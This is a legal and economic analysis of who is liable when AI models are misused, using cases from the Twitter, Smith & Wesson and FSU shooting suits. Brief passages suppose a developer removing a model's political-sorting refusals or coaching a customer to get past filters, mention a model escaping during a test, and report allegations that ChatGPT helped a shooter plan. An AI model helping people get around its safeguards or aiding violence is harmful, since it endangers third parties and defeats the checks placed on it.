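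The United States has used a different method against spyware companies, restricting what they can buy. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, and in July 2023 it added Intellexa and Cytrox, which sold the Predator spyware. Anyone who wants to send a listed company American goods, software or technology needs a licence. The governments where these companies are based still regulate their sales. A country can therefore use a list like this to put pressure on a vendor that it has no power to license, but this depends on its government being willing to act, and an administration can also remove companies from the list.

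American controls on AI have focused on competition with China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The controls on advanced chips lasted. In July 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring licences for sales of controlled items to police and security services in countries under American arms embargoes, which is close to what the example calls for. It had not adopted that rule when Joe Biden left office.

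Domestic courts can enforce licensing laws against the government when someone brings a case. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because they had not tried to determine whether the Saudi-led coalition's earlier air strikes in Yemen broke the law of war. The ruling required ministers to assess the evidence but left the conclusion to them. The government made its assessment, described the violations it found as isolated incidents and resumed licensing in 2020. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

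### Nicaragua v. Germany

The ICJ may soon have to say more about the responsibility of exporting states. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its military, political and financial support for Israel during the war in Gaza. It claims that Germany failed to prevent genocide, assisted violations of the law of war and did not ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Israel rejects the allegation of genocide as politically motivated. Germany supplied 31% of Israel's imports of major arms between 2021 and 2025, according to *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide by Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that sides with Nicaragua.

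Nicaragua first asked for emergency orders, which the court refused by fifteen votes to one on 30 April 2024. Germany had described its licensing system to the judges and told them that the value of the military equipment it licensed for Israel had fallen sharply since November 2023. A working licensing system evidently helps a government in court. The judges also declined to dismiss the case and reminded all states of their obligations when they supply arms to parties to a conflict.

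Germany then objected that the court should not hear the case, arguing among other things that no proper legal dispute existed when Nicaragua sued and that much of the claim falls outside the court's jurisdiction. The judges heard both sides from 7 to 10 September 2026. Van den Berg (2026), in *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, reported that a ruling on these objections was expected before the end of the year, but the court had apparently not ruled by early December. If the case continues, a final judgment is years away.

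The objection with the widest consequences rests on the *Monetary Gold* principle. Longobardo (2026), in *The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections*, examines whether it makes Nicaragua's case against Germany inadmissible. The principle comes from a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the Second World War. The ICJ refused to decide who should get the gold, because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania, which was not a party, had wronged Italy. Germany says that Nicaragua's claims likewise require the court to find that Israel, which is not a party, broke the law. Nicaragua answers that it is suing over Germany's own conduct and duties.

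Germany's argument is strongest against claims of aid or assistance, because a state can be responsible under Article 16 only if the state it helped committed a wrongful act. It also has some force against the claim that Germany failed to prevent genocide, since that duty is breached only if genocide occurs. It is weakest against a duty that arises from risk alone, such as a duty to assess a sale before approving it, because a judge can decide whether Germany assessed the sale properly without deciding what Israel did with the weapons.

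Article 16 covers one state's part in another's wrongful act. If the court accepts Germany's objection in full, the article will be almost unenforceable at the ICJ against arms suppliers, unless the state they supplied can be brought into the same case.

### Carrying out the duty through cloud companies

A government that accepts a duty of care still needs a way to know what people do with AI on its territory. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that governments work through cloud providers, which own the computers and can monitor certain uses and cut off access. Governments could require providers to check customers' identities, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend particular customers. These duties would be proportionate to the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the provider knows, and how much control and leverage it has over the customer.

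The paper places any duty under international law on the state, not on cloud companies, and the state would meet that duty by regulating the companies. The proposal mainly addresses cyber operations, influence campaigns and surveillance that put pressure on another country without amounting to a use of force.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not made the rule final by the end of the Biden administration.

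The approach would catch V's tool in some cases and miss it in others. If V rents servers in B, the provider can find out that V sells to governments, and a duty to report work for foreign police would alert B to the contract. If the police run the tool on their own machines, no cloud company is involved. A provider that checks only its direct customer would learn V's name but nothing about the police. The approach would also intrude on other customers, since a provider has to look quite closely at what its customers are doing to recognise the ranking of dissidents.

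### What B and C would have to answer for

The case against State B is strongest if it approved the sale. The licence was a positive act, the tool helped the police choose whom to detain, and B is bound by the ban on torture. If the licensing file contained reports that A's police routinely torture dissidents, B had the knowledge that Article 16 requires, and its officials must have been practically certain of what would follow. B would then avoid responsibility under Article 16 only if the article were read to include a strict intent requirement. If B checked carefully and V lied about the buyer, B is not responsible under Article 16 and has probably met any duty of care as well.

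If B's law did not require a licence for the sale, the claim against B is very weak. On the traditional view, B's inaction is not aid, and the duty of care that might make inaction unlawful has not been shown to cover a foreign government's treatment of its own citizens.

State C is further removed from the misuse. It let D license a general-purpose model to V, a software company in B, which seemed to be a friendly country, and C's law may not have required an export licence for that. Even if C did issue one, it helped V rather than state A, and it knew nothing about the police. Once a newspaper reports what V's tool does, C can no longer claim ignorance. If D hosts the model, C could order D to suspend V's access, provided C's law gives it that power, but international law probably does not oblige C to do so.

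The answer changes if the police of A use the tool to break into the phones of exiled dissidents in a neighbouring country, and the model runs on D's servers in C. A computer on C's territory is then being used against the rights of another state, which is the situation the Corfu Channel rule describes. Once the neighbouring government notifies C, the states that regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding would say that C has to act. If the police have their own copy of the model, nothing is happening on C's territory, and the neighbouring government would have a much weaker complaint against C.

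## The case for strict liability of frontier developers, and the case against it

To get compensation from developer D under the rules described so far, a survivor would generally have to prove that D knew about the torture or was careless. D holds most of the evidence of either. Under strict liability, the survivor would not have to prove knowledge or carelessness, but would still have to show that D's model caused the harm.

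### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would apply this rule to AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for American state legislatures to copy. It has no legal force until a state passes it.

Under the bill, a frontier developer is strictly liable if its model causes any of the following:

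- the death of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months, across all of one developer's models. Below these thresholds, victims have to rely on existing law. If the police of state A seriously injured 60 dissidents, D would owe nothing under the bill, but it might be liable if they injured 600 in a year. Mass surveillance and wrongful imprisonment wouldn't count by themselves, however many people they affected.

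The bill covers companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on the scale listed above. Only these companies are liable under the bill, which exempts companies that build products on the model, resellers, cloud providers, universities and end users. Vendor V, which built the tool for ranking dissidents, is therefore exempt, and the police of state A probably are too. Both remain liable under any other law that applies to them.

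Under strict liability, the developer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, or that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. A 2025 California statute already stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). The developer's remaining defence is to contest causation, for instance by arguing that its contribution was too remote from the harm.

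This matters for state misuse because the bill has no general rule on misuse by third parties. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the example of a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon, so the institute evidently means the bill to cover some deliberate misuse. But a judge would still have to decide whether the model or its user "caused" the deaths. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American courts usually don't hold a defendant liable for misuse it couldn't have foreseen, and that some have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable. D would certainly argue that police officers caused the torture, and the bill has no rule for deciding that question.

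The bill has a more specific rule for published weights. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of models derived from it. Neither the time limit nor the foreseeability limit applies to a developer that hosts its model. Unless a court also applied the general rule to published weights, a developer that gave up all control over its model could face less liability than one that kept control.

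If several frontier developers worked on the model, they have joint and several liability, meaning victims can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That developer can then recover part of the money from the others. The bill also cancels contracts that would make smaller companies like V reimburse D.

### The comparison with blasting

The institute bases its proposal on an old common-law rule about abnormally dangerous activities. A contractor that blasts rock near houses has to pay for the damage, however carefully it laid the charges. According to the bill, frontier AI development is similar because it creates a high risk of grave harm, reasonable care can't eliminate that risk, and only a few companies profit from it.

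Judges could in theory extend the rule to AI without a statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts consider an activity's value to society and are reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities. Courts also don't usually apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

The last point weakens the analogy most. The contractor sets off the explosion itself, whereas D is more like the company that made the dynamite. The analogy works well for harm that begins in D's own laboratory, such as a model escaping during a test, and fairly well for a model that D hosts, because D never gives up possession. It works badly for a copy running on a police force's own computers. The bill would therefore change the law on state misuse, and its supporters need a better reason than the blasting cases. The economics of accident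 prevention may provide one.

### Who can prevent the harm cheaply

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys how the threat of paying damages affects behaviour, including how much care people take and whether they take part in a risky activity at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws on Shavell's work for the rule that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) at the lowest cost. A party that faces no liability will spend too little on prevention.

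Suppose that the expected harm from a government's use of an AI system is 100. The developer could prevent 30 of it by spending 5 on safeguards, the vendor could prevent 20 by spending 4 on customer checks, and the state using the system could prevent 40 by spending 10 on reviewing its decisions.

| Situation | Spent on prevention | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state is liable, and it is immune | 0 | 100 | 100 |
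| The developer alone acts | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Developer and vendor share liability equally | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| All three act | 19 | 10 | 29 |

In the first case nobody expects to pay damages, so nobody spends anything. In the third case, safeguards save the developer 15 (half of 30) for a cost of 5, and checks save the vendor 10 for a cost of 4, so both companies act. If each of the three parties had to pay a third of the damages, the state would save about 13 by spending 10, so it would act as well.

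The figures don't support making the developer solely liable. Its safeguards prevent the most harm for their cost, but the state's review prevents more harm in total. If only one party could act, the state would be the best choice, with a total cost of 70. State immunity is the usual obstacle to holding the state liable.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions, including that the three measures prevent different harms. If they overlapped, so that each prevented only its percentage of the harm the others had missed, the remaining harm would be about 34 and the total would be about 53 instead of 29.

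The argument also assumes that the companies expect to lose in court. With liability split equally, the developer would stop paying for safeguards if victims had less than a one-in-three chance of winning, because the safeguards would then save it less than the 5 they cost. The vendor would stop if the chance were below 40%. A torture survivor suing a foreign software company may well have worse odds than that, so this is probably the least realistic assumption.

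Developers must also be able to pay. Shavell (2008) covers what economists call the judgment-proof problem, where an injurer has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing 1,000, and safeguards costing 5 would cut the chance to 7%. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by 30, but a developer with assets of 100 would reduce its expected liability by only 3, so it wouldn't buy them.

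The figures also depend on the state wanting to prevent the harm. This is plausible for an army that might bomb a school by mistake, but state A's police were torturing people on purpose, and no review of their own would have stopped them. In a case like that, the best available total is 59.

Contracts can also change the results. A developer that was solely liable would pay for the vendor's checks, since spending 4 on them saves it 20. The institute's bill would let the developer do this or make checks a condition of the licence, but would not let it recover damages from the vendor by contract. Such reimbursement is the simplest way to give the vendor a reason to be careful.

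Even after both companies have acted, 50 of harm remains. Under ordinary negligence law the victims would bear it, because the companies took reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the companies would. The safeguards can be identical under both rules, so the argument for strict liability can't rest only on making D more careful. It also has to rest on compensating victims, or on making D reconsider whether to supply risky customers at all. The law has traditionally put all of this remaining harm on one side. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) analyses dividing it.

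### Ramakrishnan's objections

The figures leave out the technology's benefits, which are central to the case against strict liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends ordinary negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the 2024 piece on the same subject. American courts are already hearing negligence claims against OpenAI over harm to its users.

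Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes the developer pay for all the harm its model does, while most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a cybersecurity tool produces 120 in benefits, of which its developer receives 30, and causes 50 in harm when criminals misuse it. Society gains 70 if the developer releases the tool, but under strict liability the developer would lose 20, so it doesn't release it. A court applying negligence law can consider the wider benefits when it decides whether the developer acted reasonably.

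This is a serious objection for general-purpose models, since D would have to pass the cost of lawsuits on to hospitals and schools as well as to V. It is much weaker for a product like V's, which does the public no good.

Negligence law can also cover cases that narrower rules would miss, such as when somebody steals an inadequately secured model, or when a company carelessly entrusts a dangerous model to a bad customer. D may have done something close to the latter. But Ramakrishnan accepts that victims can struggle to prove carelessness, and proposes letting a jury infer it when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes going further by making the company prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The second proposal would help the survivors more, because a model that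 accurately ranks dissidents at a customer's request hasn't obviously malfunctioned, but D could still have to explain why it had no safeguard against that use.

Ramakrishnan's more troubling argument applies to liability in general. Fear of lawsuits discourages a company from investigating or disclosing the dangers of its own models, just as the knowledge test for accomplices discourages it from asking about its customers. Society relies on the same few companies to discover those dangers, so Ramakrishnan calls after-the-fact liability "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

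Strict liability might reduce this problem. Claimants wouldn't have to prove that D was at fault, so an internal memo showing that D knew of a risk would be less useful to them. In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung listed strict liability for certain risks as one possible remedy, alongside a legal duty to investigate those risks. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem completely, because D's records could still help to prove that its model caused the harm.

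Van der Merwe and colleagues give further reasons not to rely on lawsuits. Cases can take years, and judges sometimes limit damages for very large disasters. Companies also act on their own estimates of the risk, so the ones that most underestimate it may release the most.

Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI before release, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. That conclusion is strong for bioweapons and cyberattacks, where a tester can look for a dangerous ability, but weaker for state misuse. V's tool sorts names, summarises files and produces scores, and a regulator could hardly refuse to approve a model because it can do those things. The danger came from the customer, so a check on sales would have been more useful than a check on the model.

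A legislature doesn't have to choose between the two. The institute's bill leaves regulators' powers and ordinary negligence claims in place. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different AI harms need different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes. Because selling software differs from blasting, their approach seems a better starting point than one rule for every frontier model.

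### Dividing liability by statute

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes developers and deployers liable in proportion to their fault for unlawful discrimination when an automated system materially influenced a decision about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or essential government services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, which revises the state's 2024 AI act, on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, 2026).

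A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to by contract. The law creates no new joint and several liability and no new right to sue. It voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

Policing isn't on Colorado's list, so the law wouldn't cover the example, but another legislature could copy its approach. Suppose a court awarded a survivor $1 million and put 80% of the fault on V and 20% on D. If each owed only its own share, V would owe $800,000 and D $200,000, and the survivor would lose the $800,000 if V went bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the survivor could collect the full $1 million from D, which would then have to pursue V for the $800,000.

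D might not owe even the $200,000, because it never intended or advertised its model for ranking dissidents. Colorado also excludes from its definition of "developer" a company whose component ends up in a covered system without its actual knowledge, which again gives D a reason not to ask where its model ends up. But the contract could work against D if it has an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's usage rules say. D would then find it harder to argue that a particular use was outside the agreement.

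The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers new products from December 2026, instead requires a victim to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that the directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software, so D could be liable for a defect in its model even though V sold the finished tool. If a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage, Article 13 doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

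The last rule could help victims of a government, but it requires a defect, which produces odd results. Suppose police use a tool to find a dissident, the tool also flags a stranger with a similar name, and the police torture both. The stranger could argue that the tool was defective, but the dissident probably couldn't, although both suffered the same crime.

A further difficulty is that a customer may remove the safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that this should shift liability from the developer towards the deployer or user. Blycha and colleagues would assign liability for each layer of a system to whoever controls that layer, and point out that naming V as the owner of the finished system doesn't make V responsible for parts it can't control. Both ideas are sensible, but a survivor would need access to the companies' technical records to use them.

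### How mock jurors divide the fault

Rules that divide fault depend on the people who apply them, who are often jurors in American civil trials. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how jurors might divide fault when generative AI is involved. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

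The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.
3. Participants learned how the law turns fault into money, with a live calculator, and could revise their answers. A randomly chosen third saw rules without thresholds. The others saw a rule with one, for example that a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing.

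In the first phase, 69 of the 190 people (36%) who passed a comprehension check in both cases gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. When they had to reassign that fault, they put more on the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had blamed the AI. That measure assumes the company should take over the AI's entire share. On a more lenient measure, which allows for spreading the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' shares, blame shifted in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

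Learning about the thresholds made little difference. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Across all four rules, the share of outcomes favouring the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, a small but statistically significant increase. No rule had a clear effect by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that when several parties have deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, they should be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect from the company even if jurors put much of the blame on a user with no money. They admit that joint and several liability wouldn't help when blame is shifted only to the victim, as it was in 23 of the 97 judgments.

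The results are a reason for caution about dividing fault, but they are weak evidence about D and the police of state A. All four cases were accidents, none involved a government, and participants decided alone instead of deliberating with other jurors. The scenarios also treated the developer and deployer as one company, so participants did not have to choose between companies like D and V. Jurors in a torture case might well put nearly all the blame on the police. If the police were immune and each company had to pay only its own share, the survivors would then recover almost nothing.

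### Channelled liability and compensation funds

The law can avoid arguments over shares by channeling liability, which means naming one party that victims can claim from, whoever was at fault. International conventions do this for nuclear power by making the plant operator liable. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system of liability and compulsory insurance for the industry. The institute's bill partly follows this approach by creating a new claim against frontier developers, but it leaves victims free to sue others under existing law.

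Channelling liability to one party makes it obvious whom to sue, and that party can buy insurance. But insurers may be unable to price unprecedented disasters, and they usually insist on a cap. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that for nuclear accidents the state often has to cover losses above the insurance limit. A government might accept that in return for electricity, but it would be harder to justify for a company's sales of AI to foreign police.

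A compensation fund goes further by paying victims without a lawsuit against a particular company. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites two American models. The Superfund law makes those who contributed to a polluted site pay for cleaning it up, and any contributor that wants to pay a smaller share has to prove that it should. The federal vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper proposes an AI fund that would supplement fault-based claims.

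A fund would have a big advantage for the survivors from state A, because it could pay them without any court having to judge a foreign government or work out how much D's model contributed. An administrator would still have to decide who had been tortured and whether an AI system was involved, but could accept weaker evidence than a court.

Tran doubts that countries could build such arrangements together, because governments are competing over AI and have different standards of compensation. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good in the way that vaccines do. Suppose companies paid instead, with every developer contributing a flat 20 a year. In the invented figures, D would then gain nothing by spending 5 on safeguards, and the expected harm would stay at 100. Contributions would have to depend on a company's record or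 the riskiness of its customers, so somebody would have to investigate those customers.

State A would also pay nothing unless the fund could recover the money from it. Other governments would have to be willing to press for payment, for example by seizing assets that immunity doesn't protect or by making repayment a condition of new export licences.

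## When supplying a general-purpose AI model counts as assistance

To decide whether developer D was an accomplice to the torture of the survivors from state A, a court must first settle whether supplying a general-purpose model counts as help. A compensation fund could pay the survivors without anyone deciding whether D had helped. People who think only the state user should be responsible say that supplying a model doesn't count as help, just as supplying the police station with electricity doesn't. People who want to prosecute suppliers say it can, once the supplier knows who is using the model and for what.

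American courts have considered when supplying a product or service counts as assistance in cases about social networks, gun makers and a courier company. Their rulings favour suppliers more than the knowledge test in customary international law or French law does, so a defence that succeeds in an American court might fail in a French one.

### Twitter and the nightclub attack

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of Islamic State. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube, under an American law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, that their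 recommendation algorithms had helped it find an audience, and that the companies had earned advertising money from its posts.

The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in May 2023. Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) contains the official summary of the decision. The judges started from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeal ruling about a woman who kept the accounts for a burglar she lived with. She had to pay damages for a murder he committed during a break-in, although she wasn't there. Under that ruling, a claimant has to show three things:

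- Somebody else committed a wrong that caused the injury.
- The defendant was generally aware of having a role in something unlawful.
- The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The Supreme Court warned against treating these elements as a rigid code. Their purpose is to identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other. A claimant also needs stronger evidence of intentional help when the help is less closely connected to the crime, according to the opinion, as quoted by Courthouse News.

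Alassaf's family met the first two requirements but not the third. They didn't allege that anyone had planned the attack on the platforms, or that the companies had treated Islamic State differently from their billions of other users. The algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to watch it. The family mainly complained that the companies had removed too few accounts, but could identify no duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for illegal ends. If knowing about such customers were enough, the companies would have aided every Islamic State attack. MTSU's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas comparing the platforms to phone companies, which people don't normally accuse of aiding "illegal drug deals brokered over cell phones".

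The family also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved Islamic State videos and shared advertising revenue with the group. The court rejected this too, because the complaint did not include the amounts shared, the number of accounts or a description of the videos. A more detailed allegation might have succeeded, which matters for a developer that reviews a customer before signing a contract.

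How far the ruling protects D depends largely on facts that were missing from Alassaf's case. The police of state A use the tool to choose whom to detain, so its connection to the crime is much closer. A model writes its answers itself, whereas Twitter displayed what its users had written, so the model is harder to describe as mere infrastructure. The platforms screened almost nothing before users uploaded it, but a developer that hosts a model can run filters over every request. D also granted V a licence, whereas the platforms were open to the public. On the other hand, most uses of D's model are harmless, and harmless use was central to the court's comparison with email and telephones.

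Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but called the opinion "narrow in important respects", according to *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023). An AI case with different facts could therefore end differently.

### Mexico and the gun makers

In June 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to guns, a far more dangerous product, and ruled 9–0 against Mexico. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers sell weapons illegally to people who supplied the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico tried to fit its claim into an exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the illegal sales.

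The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on an American law blog, reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting normally requires an act, and that failing to act rarely counts unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. An ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

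For contrast, Kagan described *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors.

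Mexico could show nothing similar. It hadn't named the rogue dealers or shown that the manufacturers knew who they were. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers accused of the crimes. Mexico also complained about how the guns were designed and marketed, including military-style rifles and models with Spanish names. The court replied that many law-abiding people buy these guns too.

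D's place in its supply chain is much the same. V stands between D and the police, and at first D knew nothing about them. D would almost certainly win in an American court on those facts.

The case is harder if D learns from a newspaper what V's customer does. D could no longer rely on Mexico's failure to identify the dealers, because V and the police have been identified. But D could still argue that it treated V like any other customer. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on ordinary terms could ever be enough by itself to count as assistance. That is a generous rule for suppliers. The Dutch courts convicted van Anraat because of what he knew, and treating all customers equally would be a weak excuse for knowingly selling to a torturer.

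A 2025 case comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, starts from the economic point that lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harm that would otherwise cost them nothing. Accomplice law gives companies little reason to prevent misuse they know about if failing to stop it almost never counts as assistance.

The statute that protects gun makers doesn't cover AI developers, however. Someone suing D in the United States could therefore allege negligence instead of aiding and abetting, as several plaintiffs are now doing against OpenAI.

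### Backpage and FedEx

Criminal cases help distinguish ordinary business from assistance. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two American prosecutions.

In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified advertising website, and charged seven people involved in running it with crimes including facilitating prostitution. According to the indictment, employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them. They coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules and capped the number of child exploitation alerts they sent to the national centre that collects them. The company also pursued this market when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. A jury convicted three more officers.

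FedEx delivered medicines for online pharmacies that sold controlled drugs without proper prescriptions. Prosecutors charged it in 2014, alleging that drug regulators and Congress had warned it several times and that it kept delivering for pharmacies even after their owners had been arrested or convicted. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended to help. He also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop serving online pharmacies. Four days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case without explanation.

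Just Security distinguishes the companies by how detailed their help was, whether it mainly served wrongdoers, and whether they had shaped their business around wrongdoers. All three factors can be applied to V and D.

| | Backpage | FedEx | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the help | Staff edited individual advertisements and coached advertisers | The same deliveries it offered everyone | A ranking of dissidents, built for police | A standard model |
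| Who mainly benefited | People selling illegal services | Mostly lawful customers | Police who detain dissidents | Mostly lawful users |
| Business strategy | Pursued prostitution advertising | Online pharmacies were a small part of its business | Sells the ranking tool to the police of A | Sells to anyone |

V looks much more like Backpage, although a prosecutor would still have to show that V meant to help with torture and not just with finding dissidents. D looks like FedEx. D would begin to resemble Backpage if its engineers trained a special version of the model that no longer refused to sort people by their political opinions, or if its support staff showed V how to word requests to get past the filters. If D offered V a discount for its heaviest use after it learned of the torture, that would resemble the morphine sales.

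Two prosecutions are a small basis for a general test, and the FedEx case is the weaker of the two because no judge ruled on it. But the three factors closely fit the Supreme Court's reasoning, and prosecutors can prove them from emails, product plans and price lists. Allegations like those against FedEx can also be expensive without a ruling. UPS paid $40 million to settle similar ones.

American prosecutors seem reluctant to go further. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency, but added that the law is technology neutral. The next administration could change this policy.

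### The Florida State University shooting

The lawsuits over mass shootings directly test a frontier developer's liability. They raise the same question as state misuse does about what a developer must do about dangerous users. But the users in these cases were private individuals, so the cases can't settle what a company owes the victims of a foreign government. Nearly everything in them is also still an allegation.

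On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed the chatbot to alert someone to "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

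OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, probably Joshi's. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

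Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT discussed with Ikner how many deaths would attract national attention and, minutes before the shooting, told him how his handgun worked. Florida took several of these details from Joshi's complaint, so the two documents aren't independent evidence, though state prosecutors have also reviewed the chat logs.

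Florida accuses ChatGPT of aiding and abetting the shooting, but a chatbot can't have the state of mind that an accomplice needs. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the state's actual legal claims as unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and much of its complaint concerns advertising and children's data. Florida could therefore win without a court deciding that OpenAI assisted in the shooting.

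The only reported ruling in the state's case is about which court should hear it. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, arguing that its references to a federal children's privacy law raised questions for federal judges (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

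Florida prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs. It was still under way in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An investigation isn't a charge, and according to Just Security, American law would require prosecutors to prove that the company purposefully helped, and a chatbot that answers everyone's questions is poor evidence of that.

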